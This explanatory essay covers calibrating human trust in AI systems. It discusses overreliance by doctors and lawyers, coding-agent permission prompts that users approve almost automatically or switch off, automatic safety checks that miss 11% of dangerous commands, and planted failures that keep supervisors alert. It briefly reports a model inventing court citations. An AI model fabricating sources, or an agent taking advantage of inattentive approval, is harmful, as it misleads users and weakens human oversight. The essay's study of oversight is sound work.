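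The trust doctors reported after one problem predicted how they responded to the AI's diagnosis on the next. When the AI was wrong and doctors had first chosen a different diagnosis, they switched to its answer 26% of the time if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason combined the answers of all participants, so this does not prove that rising trust caused the doctors to accept more wrong advice. Part of the difference may be between trusting people and sceptical ones. Participants also accepted correct advice more often when their trust was higher. Whether higher trust helps overall depends on how often the AI is right when the user is wrong.

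Records of real incidents are less informative about how individual users change. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The number of incidents involving overreliance rose as AI spread, but their share of the total stayed fairly steady. We would expect this pattern if more people were using AI and each was about as careful as before.

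Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models encourage overreliance because they write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong. Readers can easily mistake good style for accuracy. In one of their examples, lawyers submitted a brief citing six court decisions that a model had invented. An invented citation has the same format as a genuine one, so a reader has to look it up to find the mistake.

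Trust does not always grow with use. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on people who corrected an AI's output. In one, the AI drew boxes around objects in images. People who adjusted the boxes thought the AI was less accurate than did people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Both groups thought it got worse over time, although its accuracy stayed the same.

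When Honeycutt and colleagues moved the experiment to text, participants' impression reversed. The AI picked out the words that best indicated a passage's topic, and participants could change its list. They thought it became more accurate over time, although again it had not. One reason may be that a misplaced box is easy to see, whereas the best words for a topic are partly a matter of opinion, but the tasks also differed in other ways. If errors that are hard to see do have this effect, that is worrying for advice about careers or business strategy, where users rarely learn that an answer was wrong and may feel that the advice keeps getting better.

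### Approving a coding agent's actions

Programmers increasingly use AI agents, which can run commands and edit files as well as answer questions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn these requests off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

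Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This makes sense, because someone who has to approve each action has little need to interrupt.

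The data can't show whether the new kind of supervision works as well as the old. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of these reasons involve danger. The most experienced users are also unusual. The study covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in the data five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who had a bad experience early on probably stopped long before reaching 750 sessions.

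Approving every step may not be very safe either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requested commands are probably harmless, so users could approve that many without being careless. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

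The decline fits the idea that each harmless request makes people less careful with the next, though boredom or tiredness could also explain it. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so programmers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic published these figures to support a product change that affects how easy the product is to use for longer tasks.

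If ordinary users are about as inattentive, approving many commands without noticing a problem is weak evidence that the commands are safe. Someone who would spot 13.6% of dangerous commands, and has approved 1,000 commands without spotting one, can rule out only a rate of dangerous commands above about 2.2%, compared with 0.3% for someone who would spot them all. Users would notice some dangerous commands afterwards, for example if files were deleted, but they might not notice one that quietly copied a password to a stranger.

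The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that the AI industry is undergoing the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. In his view, people know that AI output is unreliable and that attackers can manipulate it, but they grow used to skipping safeguards because nothing has gone wrong yet. Claude Code's usage figures fit his description fairly well. By mid-2026, 62% of users had bypassed permission requests or told the program to stop asking before it ran shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

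In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the requests with an automatic check by default for most individual and team subscribers. Unlike NASA, the company had first measured how well each safeguard worked. In its study, the automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

### Giving up on a good algorithm

People can also lose trust too quickly. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five studies in which participants chose to stake their earnings on either a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and his colleagues called this **algorithm aversion**.

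People may expect too much of automation at the start. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) write that people generally assume automation is perfect and quickly lose trust when it makes a mistake. They describe a system on F-16 fighters that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. One pilot told researchers that a single error would probably make pilots switch it off. According to Hobbs and Li, the system has saved 13 pilots since 2014, so switching it off after one error could lead to far more deaths than the error did. Its designers made it wait until a human pilot would already have pulled up, so that it would rarely interfere unnecessarily.

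A mistake shows that a system is imperfect, but it is often a poor reason to stop using it. Suppose a person's forecasts are right 80% of the time, and an algorithm's accuracy seems equally likely to be 90% or 70%. The algorithm then gets nine out of ten forecasts right. That record is 3.2 times as likely at 90% accuracy as at 70%, so the probability that the algorithm is better than the person rises from 50% to 76%. Someone who stopped using it because of the one error would be ignoring the nine correct forecasts.

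People tend to rely on a system too much when its errors are rare or hard to notice, and when they are too busy to look for them. They tend to abandon it when an error is obvious and they have an alternative, such as their own judgement, that they hold to a lower standard. The same person can make both mistakes with one system. In the spacecraft experiment, students who saw no early failures trusted the aid more and more until its first wrong diagnosis, and then trusted it slightly less than they had at the start. Those who saw a failure early regained trust only slowly over the next 15 correct diagnoses.

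### Keeping trust in line with reliability

Warning people that a system can fail is not enough. The students in the spacecraft experiment and the drivers in Sweden had all been warned, but many still followed bad advice or hit the obstacle. Letting people experience failures seems to work better. Reichenbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which operators who had seen an automated aid fail during training were less complacent when they later worked with it. In their own experiment, too, one early failure was followed by far fewer errors at the end.

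Training with failures can leave people expecting more errors than the system makes, so a trainer who shows ten failures in an afternoon should also say how rare they are in normal use. The training should include the kinds of failure that matter most, because an operator who has practised spotting obviously false readings may still miss a false reading that looks plausible.

An AI system can also present its advice differently depending on how much the user trusts it. When users' trust was above 8 out of 10, Srinivasan and Thomason's system added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. During these periods of high trust, this reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. When trust was below 5, the system explained why its answer might be right, which reduced rejection of correct advice by 13–31%. Always showing either kind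 of explanation was less helpful, and always showing supporting explanations made doctors in the study less accurate.

Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance when their trust was high. Showing people a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help them use its advice better when their trust was low. These methods depended on asking users to rate their trust after every problem, which would annoy most people at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from users' behaviour instead, but their estimates weren't accurate enough.

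When an agent takes many small actions, people could review only the few that can't be undone. In Anthropic's study of about a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent asked for approval only before those, a user would see about 8 requests per 1,000 actions and could read each one properly. However, an AI model classified the actions in the study, and a system that mislabelled a dangerous action as reversible would let it through without asking the user.

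Automatic checks have a similar problem. A check that blocks 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through, and users who see it work well may stop watching the agent. Planted failures, such as harmless imitations of dangerous actions, can reveal whether users have stopped watching and help keep them alert. If real errors reach users once in 1,000 actions, planting one in every 100 makes users see errors about 11 times as often. Users should learn afterwards which errors were planted, so that they don't abandon a good system because of them.
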